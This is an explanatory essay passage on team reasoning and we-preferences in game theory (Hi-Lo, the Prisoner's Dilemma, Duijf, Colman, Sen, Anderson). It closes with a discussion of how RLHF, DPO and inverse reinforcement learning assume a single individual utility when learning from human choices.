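Colman is right that High is *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than Low and sometimes better. If Ann thinks there is any chance that Ben will choose High, she should choose it too. But if she is certain he will choose Low, both actions give her 0, so she has no reason to prefer High. Colman's theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that players avoid weakly dominated actions. Without it, (Low, Low) remains possible here, as it does in the models of fairness.

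We can repair the theorem by giving each player a payoff of 1 for doing her own part and 0 for anything else, whatever the others do. Her part is then strictly better than every alternative, and the predicted profile is the only equilibrium. The repaired version supports Colman's point about mimicry at least as well as the original. But it loses the natural interpretation he gave his payoffs, that the players want the predicted outcome so much that they regard all others as equally bad, because Ann now gets 1 for going to the café even if Ben never turns up.

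Duijf's function has the same feature. With γ at 0 and δ at 1, Ann gets 2 for High and 1 for Low, whatever Ben does. Colman asks why anyone would think about her choice this way. Duijf's explanation is that if Ann is alone in the café, she can see herself as having done her part in the better plan, while alone on the platform she would have done her part in the worse one. People may well take some comfort in having been in the right place, but it is less plausible that they go to the café to get that comfort.

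Still, Duijf's function lets us calculate the theory's prediction in each game from the team's payoffs alone, whereas Colman's method requires us to know the prediction already. But to calculate it, we have to find the best profile compatible with each of Ann's actions, which is most of what a team reasoner does. Colman reasonably describes this as a roundabout way of reverse-engineering the team's solution.

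Colman also objects that Duijf's method works only on material payoffs. If Ann and Ben's utilities really are 2, 1 and 0, changing these numbers changes what they want, so the method solves a different game. Binmore argues similarly about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection is decisive if the question is why two rational people with exactly these utilities should choose High. It has less force against an economist trying to explain an experiment, because she knows how much money the participants could win but not what else they cared about.

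Colman's other main objection is that the agent in Duijf's model is always the individual, never the group. An argument about what Ann should do is not equivalent to an argument about what Ann and Ben should do, even if either would lead her to go to the café. He also mentions the theory of *Berge equilibrium*, which changes how people reason but keeps the individual as the agent. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's action is the best one for the other player. The theory can explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the choice of High in Hi-Lo, where what is best for Ben is also best for Ann.

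Duijf had considered the suggestion that team reasoning is irreducible because it is a different way of reasoning. He replied that this is hard to assess without a theory of how one kind of reasoning reduces to another, and hard to test without a reliable way to find out how people reason. He also does not want to make team reasoning superfluous. If a theory of individual utility only has to agree with team reasoning about what people should choose, Duijf has shown that it can. Colman's theorem, once repaired, shows that it can also agree with any other theory that makes a definite prediction.

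### Using one function for several games

An individual utility function can therefore always represent a we-preference in the weak sense that it reproduces the choice. Predicting choices in new situations is harder, because the modeller must set the utilities before seeing the choices.

Suppose we keep Ann's weights fixed but change the Hi-Lo payoffs to 10 for matching on High and 9 for matching on Low. Duijf's function now rules out (Low, Low) only if δ is more than nine times γ. A team reasoner who knows that her partner is also a team reasoner chooses High however small the difference in payoffs. Duijf's function guarantees the same choices in every game with a unique best profile only if γ is zero, but Duijf finds it implausible that people always ignore their own material payoff. He sees the weights as an advantage because they allow for degrees of concern between pure self-interest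 and pure team reasoning.

But even with these degrees, the function has difficulty explaining people's behaviour in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the team payoff in Hi-Lo is also the sum of the players' payoffs, (Low, Low) stops being an equilibrium when 2δ is greater than γ. The same condition determines whether someone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Anyone who defects in that game must therefore care too little about taking part for the function to rule out Low in Hi-Lo. Yet nearly everyone chooses High, while roughly half of people defect in Prisoner's Dilemmas, so many defectors presumably choose High too, which the function doesn't explain.

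Bacharach's explanation is that the same person may see Hi-Lo as a problem "for us" and the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem "for me". Duijf could let the weights vary from game to game, but he would then need to explain what makes them vary.

A more basic problem with the function appears if Ben sends word that he is already on the platform. If Ann's δ is greater than her γ, she maximizes her utility in the table by staying in the café. But almost anyone would join him. A restricted team reasoner would too, because the pair then gets 1 instead of 0.

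Any utility function that removes the equilibrium at (Low, Low) has this problem, because it must make Ann or Ben prefer High while the other is at Low. If each of them would join the other on the platform, payoffs that correctly predict this cannot also rule out (Low, Low). Duijf thinks that defenders of the incompatibility claim have to look beyond behaviour, for example to beliefs and feelings. But what people do when they know that the other has chosen Low is behaviour that an experimenter could easily observe.

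Duijf could reply that Ben's message changes the game. Now that Ben is on the platform, the best the pair can achieve is 1 if Ann joins him and 0 if she doesn't. Recalculating her utilities on this basis correctly predicts that she goes to the platform. But it also lowers her utility for sitting in the café while Ben stands on the platform from 2δ to 0, even though that outcome is the same and only what Ben could have done instead has changed.

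Recalculating doesn't help when Ben is still free to go to the café but Ann knows from long experience that he won't. Duijf's theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that everyone belongs to the team.

### Caring how an outcome came about

Duijf calls a utility function *outcome-based* if it gives the same number to any two profiles that lead to the same outcome. His own function is *process-oriented*. Ann's material payoff is 0 whenever she and Ben miss each other, but she gets more utility if she was in the café and he was on the platform than the other way round. Rabin's theory isn't purely outcome-based either, since a person may accept a small share if the other person had no choice, but resent the same share if the other person could have offered more.

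It is not irrational to care about how an outcome comes about. A runner may prefer winning a race outright to winning through the leader's disqualification. Duijf therefore argues that we can keep the standard principles of rationality and drop only the assumption that people are motivated solely by outcomes.

That assumption is useful, however. In the version of decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Once we know how much Ann values each outcome and how likely she thinks each state is, we can predict how she will choose between acts she has never considered. But if the value of missing Ben depends on where she waited and on what he could have done, we can't apply the value from one situation to another without a further rule.

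If utility can depend on anything about how an outcome arose, the axioms of utility theory rule out very little. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. Her preferences appear to violate transitivity, but they can satisfy it if "tea when I could have had coffee" and "tea when I could have had juice" count as different outcomes.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other, a limit Gold describes in her discussion of framing. On this view, Duijf has to explain why it is rational for Ann, if she fails to meet Ben, to prefer being at the café to being on the platform. The natural explanation is that going to the café was her part in the best plan for the two of them. But this reason makes sense only to someone who already thinks it matters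 what the two of them should do.

In the most demanding sense of "represent", the function must describe what Ann is trying to achieve, which is to meet Ben, preferably somewhere warm. With γ at zero, her utility in the café is the same whether or not he arrives, which is an odd description of someone who wants to meet him. With a higher γ, she cares whether he arrives, but she still values having gone to the right place for its own sake, whereas a team reasoner goes to the café because that is how the pair can meet there.

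The function may describe some people's aims better in other situations. Someone who joins a demonstration may want above all to have done her part, even if hardly anyone else turns up. Duijf's function may describe her aims better than one that includes only the size of the crowd, because participation is part of what she wants.

A theory can also fit people's choices but not their beliefs. Duijf's example is what Sugden calls the paradox of trust. Suppose that in the trust game described earlier, Ann is the investor and Ben would share the surplus with her only to return a kindness. If they both know in advance that he will share it, Ann is making a profitable investment rather than being kind, so Ben has no kindness to return.

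Two people moved only by reciprocity therefore can't both know that they will trust and repay each other, although people who do business together often seem to know this. In Sugden's theory, people can have this knowledge and still cooperate, because it assures each of them that the other will do their part. The paradox is a problem for theories of kindness and doesn't directly affect Duijf's function, but it shows that we can compare theories by the beliefs they allow as well as the choices they predict.

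### Where the team's ranking comes from

Nobody can calculate Ann's participatory utility without first knowing the team's payoffs. Duijf takes these payoffs as given, but acknowledges that if people can discover them only by team reasoning, then participatory motives require team reasoning too.

In the example of Ann and Ben's evening out, when γ is zero, Ann goes to the opera, the restaurant or the pub, depending on which rule determines the team's payoffs. Duijf's function can reproduce any of these choices, but it doesn't help us find out which one the team would make.

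An individualist would have a good reply if some formula gave the team's payoffs in terms of the members' material payoffs. Ann's utility would then depend only on facts about individuals and the actions open to them, even if she cared about more than outcomes. But in Sugden's pub example, two groups of friends can have the same private tastes and still want different things as groups. Each member would need a utility function that favours doing her part in what her group wants, which is an evening at the pub for one group and at the wine bar for the other. A modeller would have to find out what each group wants and then copy it into every member's function. She could then no longer tell from the function alone which numbers came from the person and which from the group, a problem that also arises when AI systems learn rewards from behaviour.

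Sugden's later theory has no team utility function, so there may be no team payoffs to copy. Duijf notes that this version allows two people to coordinate on Low, and he keeps the original idea that team reasoning should explain why High is the only rational choice.

Translating individual reasoning into team reasoning is much easier. As Duijf points out, we can turn any payoff transformation into a theory about teams by putting each player in a team of one and treating her utility function as the team's. This requires no new information, whereas to write team reasoning as individual reasoning we have to add the group's ranking.

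## When the "I" and "we" answers differ, which is the person's preference?

A modeller who copies a group's ranking into each member's utility function must also decide what to do with the member's original ranking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose Ann knows that Ben will cooperate. If she cooperates too, they get 3 each. If she defects, she gets 4 and he gets 0. She prefers to defect when she thinks for herself, but when she thinks as one of the pair, and assuming that the pair wants the highest total, she prefers to cooperate, because 6 is more than 4. She knows the same facts and compares the same two outcomes in both cases.

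### One person, two rankings

No single ranking can place each of two outcomes above the other. If Ann cooperates on Monday and defects on Tuesday, an economist who infers preferences only from choices has to conclude that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing, as Sen observed in *Rational Fools* (1977). The economist could also attribute some of her choices to error. If she cooperates six times in ten, a model with one ranking and some random mistakes would describe her as slightly preferring to cooperate. But she may strongly prefer cooperating when she sees the problem as "ours" and strongly prefer defecting when she sees it as "mine".

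We can repair the model by giving Ann two utility functions, one for each frame, but the modeller then has to predict which frame Ann will be in. Gold and Colman accept that team reasoning adds a new basic element to game theory, the level of agency, along with each player's beliefs about how the others see the situation. The modeller also needs evidence about Ann's frame besides her choice, such as how someone described the problem to her. Otherwise the modeller can explain anything Ann does by saying that she saw the problem as "ours" whenever she cooperated.

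Even if a model predicted Ann's frame perfectly, we wouldn't know which ranking to serve. Suppose Ann is ill and her friend Carla has to choose for her. Carla knows both rankings, and knows that Ann sees problems like this one as "ours" four times in ten. She might therefore give the team utility function a weight of 0.4 and the individual one 0.6. If the team payoff is the total, cooperating scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 and defecting scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4, so Carla should cooperate. If the team payoff is the average, cooperating scores 3 and defecting 3.2, so she should defect. But the average is half the total, so both represent the same team preference. Weighing Ann's two utility functions against each other takes a further assumption about their scales, just as adding Ann's utility to Ben's does. How often Ann thinks of herself as part of a pair is also a doubtful basis for the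 weights, since it may have little to do with how much the pair matters to her.

### No neutral standpoint

In Hi-Lo the "I" and "we" rankings agree, because the best outcome for each player is also the best for the pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they conflict. Bacharach and Sugden both deny that instrumental reasoning, which works out how to achieve a given goal, can settle the conflict. On their view every goal is the goal of some agent, so a player has to know whether that agent is herself or the pair before she can ask what would best achieve the goal.

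According to Gold and Sugden, Bacharach can say that people who think one should obviously cooperate and people who think one should obviously defect are both right, just as one person can see a duck and another a rabbit in the same drawing. Sugden lets Ann choose whether to endorse team reasoning, and he doesn't think either choice would be a mistake.

One might object that the individual's ranking should decide, because only individuals make choices. Gold and Colman reply that, strictly speaking, it is a person at a particular moment who chooses. On the evening before an exam, Ann may want to go out, although over the year she wants to pass. The Ann of that evening decides, but few people think her preference should win for that reason. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the pair's ranking should win. If Ann stays in to study, she herself later passes the exam, but if she cooperates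 with Ben, he gets what she gives up.

### Choosing the best team to join

In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, the philosopher Susan Hurley (2003) argues that it is hard to justify always taking the individual as the unit of agency. Units can overlap, so we can ask which should operate. Her later paper, *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading* (2005), argues that it can be rational to take part in a collective unit in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. On Hurley's account, a person should look at the units she could belong to, work out which would best achieve her goals, and do her part in it.

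Suppose these are Ann's goals as an individual. In Hi-Lo, she and Ben can get 2 each by acting as a unit, which is more than she can guarantee herself. But Ann cannot make Ben join. If she joins, she goes to the café, which serves her goals only if Ben is at least one-third likely to go there. In that case, best-reply reasoning already permits her to choose the café.

The philosopher Katharine Browne objects in *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) that the conditions that make team reasoning rational also make joining a team unnecessary.

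Hurley's defenders can ask why Ann expects Ben to be in the café. If she expects it because he follows the simple schema for team reasoning, then he is going because he believes she is a team reasoner too. Ann could stop being one without harm, since she would still go to the café. But if both stopped, neither would have that reason to expect the other there. So Ann may not need to be a team reasoner if Ben is one, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that neither needs to be. This limits the objection, though it doesn't give Ann an individual reason to be the one who is a team reasoner.

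The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder for Hurley, because Ann does best as an individual if Ben joins and she doesn't. Joining can benefit her only if it affects what he does. Suppose Ben cooperates only if he thinks Ann is a team reasoner, and he judges this correctly with probability *r*. If she joins and cooperates, she can expect 3*r*. If she stays out and defects, she gets 1 when he judges correctly and 4 when he doesn't, so she can expect 4 − 3*r*. She does better by joining if *r* is above two thirds.

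The philosopher David Gauthier used an argument of this sort in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The argument doesn't depend on team reasoning, because Ann would do just as well with any firm disposition to cooperate that Ben could detect, such as a habit of keeping promises. Browne's objection therefore still applies. And once Ann's disposition affects what Ben does, their situation is no longer an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which he chooses independently.

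Hurley might instead mean goals that everyone ought to pursue. If the goal is for people in general to do as well as possible, and nobody else is affected, Ann should act as one of the pair in both games, much as Regan's cooperative utilitarians would. But then Ann has already adopted a moral goal. Gold and Colman point out that philosophers since Plato have tried to show that a rational person must have moral goals, and none has done so satisfactorily. They also quote Nicholas Bardsley's objection that someone who asks herself whether to think "what am I to do?" or "what are we to do?" is already thinking in the first person singular.

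People can also ask that question together. Jane Heal, in *On Discussing What We Should Do*, thinks we should take "What should we do?" at face value and accept that people often think as joint subjects, in a way that cannot be reduced to what each thinks separately. Two friends on holiday, for example, might ask each other whether to make a plan for the day or go their own ways. They are then choosing as a "we" between "I" and "we". If Heal is right, people can start from the plural standpoint as well as from Bardsley's singular one, though the plural one is no more neutral.

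### Gauthier and Pareto-optimality

Gauthier reworked his theory in *Twenty-Five On* (2013). He contrasts maximising, in which each person makes the best reply to the others, with Pareto-optimising, in which one set of directives covers everyone. According to Gold, each person's directive is based on the assumption that the others accept their own directives, and the outcome must be efficient and divide the expected gains from cooperation fairly.

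This gives clear answers in both games. In Hi-Lo, (High, High) is the only efficient outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome from which both players gain, because a lone cooperator does worse than if nobody had cooperated. The theory also does not direct Ann to cooperate with someone who rejects his own directive.

It is less clear why Ann should follow the directive if she could gain by ignoring it. Gauthier justifies it by arguing that Pareto-optimising could belong to the morality of an actual society that is "a cooperative venture for mutual fulfilment". Ann could sincerely agree that everyone should live by this rule and still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking it. In Hi-Lo she would gain nothing by breaking it while Ben followed it, so the justification works best in the game where the two rankings don't conflict. Gauthier concedes that he has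 not yet connected this social morality to rational choice.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

Participants in the debate so far have assumed that a preference is whatever ranking a person rationally acts on. Sen thought economists asked too much of such a ranking by expecting it alone to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices.

Sen distinguished two ways of being moved by what happens to other people. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, and you act for that reason, you are acting from *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from *commitment*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann acts from sympathy if she cooperates because Ben's loss would upset her. She acts from commitment if she cooperates even though she would be better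 off defecting. In that case we can't infer from her choice what is good for her.

Sen therefore suggested that a person can have several rankings of outcomes, and that her morality is a ranking of those rankings. Ann might have these three:

- an egoistic ranking, which puts defecting while Ben cooperates first,
- a reciprocal ranking, which puts mutual cooperation first but still prefers defecting if Ben defects,
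- an altruistic ranking, on which cooperating is better whatever Ben does.

Ann might think it best to act on the altruistic ranking and worst to act on the egoistic one, and still sometimes act on the egoistic one. This lets Carla ask which ranking Ann would want to act on, as well as which one she usually acts on.

However, Gold and Sugden point out that the agent in Sen's theory is still the individual, who acts on one ranking or another. So in Hi-Lo, choosing a different ranking helps Ann no more than altruism did. The reciprocal ranking leaves a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

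### Anderson: identity before preference

Elizabeth Anderson proposed a different explanation of commitment in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), a comment on Sen's work. She argues that identity comes before preference. What it is rational for Ann to do depends on who she takes herself to be, and if she sees herself as one of a pair, she should ask what the two of them have reason to do. When she cooperates, she is acting on the pair's preference rather than overriding her own for the sake of morality. Unlike Sen's theory, this also explains why she should choose High in Hi-Lo, because she and Ben can both start their reasoning from the profile that is best for the pair.

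But Anderson has to explain which identity Ann should adopt. Anderson hopes that we can discover principles of rational self-identification, and she thinks morality requires us to identify with a community that includes all our narrower communities, which Kant called the Kingdom of Ends. Gold reports that Anderson admits she has no argument that rationality requires this. On Anderson's theory, then, which preference is Ann's depends on who Ann is, which may be a better question but is no easier to answer.

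### Wavering between frames

When Ann has to choose, she may not have settled whether she is choosing as an individual or as a member of the group. In most of his book, Bacharach wrote as if a person sees a problem either as "mine" or as "ours", though in a 1997 paper he allowed both frames to come to mind at once. In *We-Thinking and Vacillation Between Frames* (2012), Alessandra Smerilli set out to fill this gap in his theory with a model of people who waver between the two frames.

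A toy model, not Smerilli's own, shows why wavering matters. Suppose Ann keeps going over the Prisoner's Dilemma in her mind. Each time she sees it as "ours", there is a 30 per cent chance that she notices Ben could double-cross her and starts to see it as "mine". Each time she sees it as "mine", there is a 20 per cent chance that she notices what they could gain together and switches back. If she starts by seeing it as "ours", her chance of still, or again, seeing it that way changes as she thinks:

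| Times she has gone over it | Chance that she sees it as "ours" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| Many | 40% |

In Hi-Lo there is no double-cross to notice, so Ann should nearly always end up seeing the game as "ours". So the model suggests where Bacharach's probability *w* might come from and why it could be higher in one game than in another.

It also means the deadline can affect Ann's choice. She will probably cooperate if she has to answer quickly and defect if she has all day, although neither of her rankings has changed. Her longer thought is no reason to trust the slower answer more in this example, because she has learned nothing new since she first noticed both features of the game, and her later answers depend on which of them she noticed last.

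### Several groups, one person

So far Ann has had only one "we" to consider. But Sen pointed out that the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes lie between the claims of oneself and the claims of all. Ann can use Gold and Sugden's restricted schema to work out what to do once she identifies with one of these groups, but not to decide which group to identify with.

In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two robbers must each decide whether to confess. If Ann, one of the robbers, thinks only of herself, she should confess. If she thinks of herself and her partner, they should both stay silent. If she identifies with a community that includes the people they robbed, she should probably confess again. So a conflict between two rankings is not always a conflict between selfishness and morality, and the "we" answer is not necessarily the generous one.

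Combining the rankings doesn't always help. Suppose Ann has a free Saturday on which she could paint the sailing club's windows, help her neighbours build a flood barrier, or rest. The club most wants her to paint, and would otherwise prefer her to rest for Sunday's race. The neighbours most want her to help with the barrier, and would otherwise prefer her to paint, because they shelter in the clubhouse during floods and want it kept in good repair. Ann herself most wants to rest, but would rather work on the barrier, which would protect her cellar, than paint.

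| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a club member | Paint | Rest | Barrier |
| As a neighbour | Barrier | Paint | Rest |
| As a private person | Rest | Barrier | Paint |

If Ann compares each pair of options by majority vote among her three rankings, painting beats resting, resting beats the barrier, and the barrier beats painting, each by two to one. This violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent the result, although a utility function can represent each ranking separately. If she has made commitments to both groups, she may also have obligations to both, and these needn't determine which group she should disappoint.

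Gold surveyed the open questions about team reasoning and found little or nothing on how a person's different memberships interact. Hurley advises choosing the unit that best achieves one's goals, but this is of limited use here because Ann has different goals in each role.

### Which we-preferences would she stand by?

Some we-preferences seem less like the person's own than others. Sugden's friends might go to the pub because they are attached to being a pub crowd, or only because each is afraid of what the others would think. We can often find out which by telling everyone what the others privately like. If the friends are relieved and go to a wine bar, they had been conforming. If they laugh and go to the pub anyway, there is a better case that the pub is what they want as a group.

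Manipulation of a frame is harder to identify. In Bacharach's theory, someone who asks "Would you like to dance?" may change the other person's frame, and there is nothing wrong with that. A manager who says "we're a family here" to get his staff to work an unpaid weekend is also trying to change their frame. But the person asking for a dance means to dance, whereas the manager does not intend to make sacrifices for the staff. If Ann works the weekend because she thinks everyone at the firm identifies with the firm, her reasoning has a false premise. She can object as a member of the team, without first deciding whether to think as an individual.

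But a manipulator doesn't always need a false premise. A politician might stir up a national feeling that everyone in the crowd really shares to win their support for a war they will later regret. We might then ask whether Ann would keep her we-preference on reflection, once she knew how it had arisen. But she also has to reflect in some frame. She might endorse the war while she is still in the crowd and reject it the next morning when she is alone.

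Requiring both frames to favour the same action would be too strict. Ann as an individual will always rank defecting first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation would never pass. A more reasonable test is whether she is willing, even when she thinks as an individual, to let the group's ranking decide such cases. She might wish she had the extra payoff and still be glad that she doesn't take it from a friend. This amounts to asking for Sen's ranking of rankings once in each frame. If Ann gives the same answer both times, Carla has good grounds for acting on it. If the answers differ, Carla would do better to ask Ann, more than once, what she wants done.

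## What do AI alignment methods assume about the people they learn from?

Carla knew both of Ann's rankings and could ask her which one to follow. AI developers usually have only a record of choices, often made by strangers comparing two chatbot answers, and they want a system that does what people would want in situations the record doesn't cover. Most methods treat this as estimating a utility function, which AI researchers usually call a reward function.

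### Choices with mistakes

People don't always choose what they like best, so a method that learns from choices needs a model of mistakes. The most common is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after a distribution in physics. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out, the probability that a person makes a choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β × the expected utility of *c*).

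If β is 0, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the best option. Between two options that differ by one unit of utility, she chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. When β is above 0, the more utility a mistake would lose her, the less often she makes it.

The utility in the formula belongs to the person choosing. It can include concern for others, but she still compares only her own options, valuing each by averaging over what others might do, which is ordinary best-reply reasoning with some noise.

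### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the original ChatGPT, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

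The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

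The formula has no term for the annotator, so *r* is a single utility function for all annotators. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by about 0.41. The difference would be the same if one person had compared the answers 100 times and picked A 60 times, whether she was wavering or was picking A for herself and the other answer for her family.

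When there are more than two possible answers, fitting one function to many people's preferences is in effect a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly combines different people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

Some researchers give each annotator a separate β, an approach described in a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). This allows some annotators to be more reliable than others. But if they all share one reward function, someone who answers from her group's point of view may just look careless.

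Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the last step of the older method, in which developers raise the expected score but subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. If *k* is the weight of the penalty, the best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

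(its original probability) × exp(*r* / *k*).

Conversely, we can calculate an answer's score from the probabilities. The score *r* equals *k* times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when we put these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the language model directly to the recorded choices. For example, if *k* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied chance that an annotator prefers A is 80 per cent. The method still fits one function to everybody's choices, so it makes the same assumption as before about whose utility it is.

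### Learning from what people do

*Inverse reinforcement learning* learns from behaviour instead of stated preferences. For example, a program might observe a driver to estimate how much she values speed compared with comfort. The method assumes that her utility is the sum of the rewards she gets at each moment, and that each reward depends on the state of the world and her action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that early versions selected the reward function that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones use the Boltzmann formula.

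The reward function is the driver's own. In the standard version, other people are part of how the world responds to her actions. If she waits at a narrow bridge for an oncoming lorry, the model represents the lorry driver much as it would represent the weather, and it cannot represent her waiting as doing her part in getting them both across.

In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a human and a machine act together. Both receive the reward

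*R*(state, human's action, machine's action, θ),

where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value, and it learns more by watching her. Because it may be wrong about what she wants, it can have reason to ask her before it acts.

Even though the human and the machine always get the same payoff, they can get stuck with a worse pair of strategies when each chooses the best reply to the other, as in the Hi-Lo game. Team reasoning is the obvious remedy. But this team's payoff is the human's individual reward, so the theory can treat Ann and her machine as a team and still treat Ann and another person, Ben, as two individuals.

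When a system serves several people, researchers often propose that it maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the argument for this to a theorem by Harsanyi, which assumes that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system must too. If we take the private tastes of the friends in Sugden's example as their utilities, such a system would send them to a wine bar instead of the pub.

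### How much still depends on comparing pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls it one piece of a larger process. Developers now also use *verifiable rewards*, which don't require anyone's preferences about the answers. A model earns such a reward when, for example, a program confirms that its answer to a math problem is correct.

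Pairwise comparisons are still standard for questions without a checkable answer, such as which of two poems is better. Lambert says in the course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that "almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings". Annotators may grade how much better one answer is, but developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that the comparisons typically come from paid annotators, and that developers rarely use social choice theory to combine them.

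Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a trend towards having a language model rank the answers instead of a person, sometimes by applying written principles. Developers can also use comparisons that people have already made. *WorldPM* (2025) takes two replies to the same post on StackExchange, Reddit or Quora and treats the one with more net votes as the preferred one. Some people vote for a reply because they enjoyed it and others because they think it is useful to the forum, but the vote total doesn't show how many people had each reason.

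In the lecture, Lambert also questions whether annotators' preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Their preferences change over time, depend on how a comparison is framed, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. These problems would arise even if each annotator were thinking only of herself.

### A constructed example

This invented example shows how a model can fit someone's choices well and still be wrong about what she wants. Ann plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 many times, always with a new partner. She expects each partner to cooperate with probability 0.9, and she cooperates 90 per cent of the time. A program has all this information and fits a Boltzmann model with β set to 1.

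| Ann's action | Her expected payoff | Her partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Defect | 9.6 | 0.6 |

If Ann cared only about her own payoff, the model would predict that she cooperates about 8 per cent of the time. The developers therefore allow for altruism by defining her utility as her own payoff plus *w* times her partner's. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2.4 and raises her partner's by 7.6, so it changes her utility by 7.6*w* − 2.4. For the model to predict that she cooperates 90 per cent of the time, this change must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. The program's estimate of *w* is therefore about 0.60.

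Ann can now pay 1 to give a stranger 3. With *w* at 0.60, giving raises her utility by about 0.81, so the program predicts that she will give 69 per cent of the time.

But suppose Ann is a team reasoner who cooperates only for mutual benefit. A 90 per cent chance of cooperation is enough assurance for her, though in one game out of ten she has doubts and defects. She never gives the gift because it would benefit only the stranger.

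| Situation | The program's prediction | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|
| Her partner will probably cooperate | Cooperates 90% of the time | Cooperates 90% of the time |
| Her partner will certainly defect | Defects 97% of the time | Defects |
| She can pay 1 to give a stranger 3 | Gives 69% of the time | Never gives |

The error doesn't depend much on the choice of β. If we re-estimate *w* with β set to 0.5, the program still predicts that Ann gives about 70 per cent of the time, and with β set to 2 it predicts about 68 per cent. The error depends more on the kind of team reasoning Ann uses. If she identified with any stranger she met and wanted the highest average payoff for the two of them, she would give, because the stranger gains more than Ann loses.

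The program could learn from seeing Ann refuse. Suppose it sees equal numbers of games and gift decisions, with β still at 1. The best-fitting *w* is about 0.41, which implies that she cooperates 68 per cent and gives 56 per cent of the time. Both predictions are wrong. If the program can also change β, it can fit both kinds of choice well, for example with *w* at 0.32 and β at about 69. But it would then predict with near certainty that she would pay 1 to give a stranger 4, which she wouldn't do either.

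### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The first problem is that the program's model cannot represent mutual benefit, which the developers could fix if they noticed it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper problem, which would remain even if a program could predict everything Ann would ever do.

They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her *planner*. It includes her reasoning, her habits and her biases. Her behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward function, but an observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for *any* reward function, some planner would lead to exactly the behaviour observed. The proof is very short, because we can choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. At least three odd explanations therefore fit anything Ann does:

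- She wants nothing, and would behave this way regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and she maximises it.
- She loses 1 for doing exactly what she does, and she always chooses the worst option.

The second works like giving a player a payoff of 1 for doing her part, which reproduces team reasoning without explaining it. In the constructed example, the program could even keep the assumption that Ann cares only about her own money, if we let β be negative. A β of about −0.92 gives a cooperation rate of 90 per cent, but it implies that Ann wants money and tends to choose whatever brings her less.

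Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out unbelievable ones like this. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ann's behaviour, and the odd ones contain little else. A sensible account of her aims and weaknesses would probably be longer. It also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and is correspondingly bad at getting it. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because description length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

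They conclude that a program needs some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it can't get these from observation. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. That makes it implausible that Ann is trying to lose money. But we still can't tell whether she is an altruist or a team reasoner, since both would be sensible ways to think.

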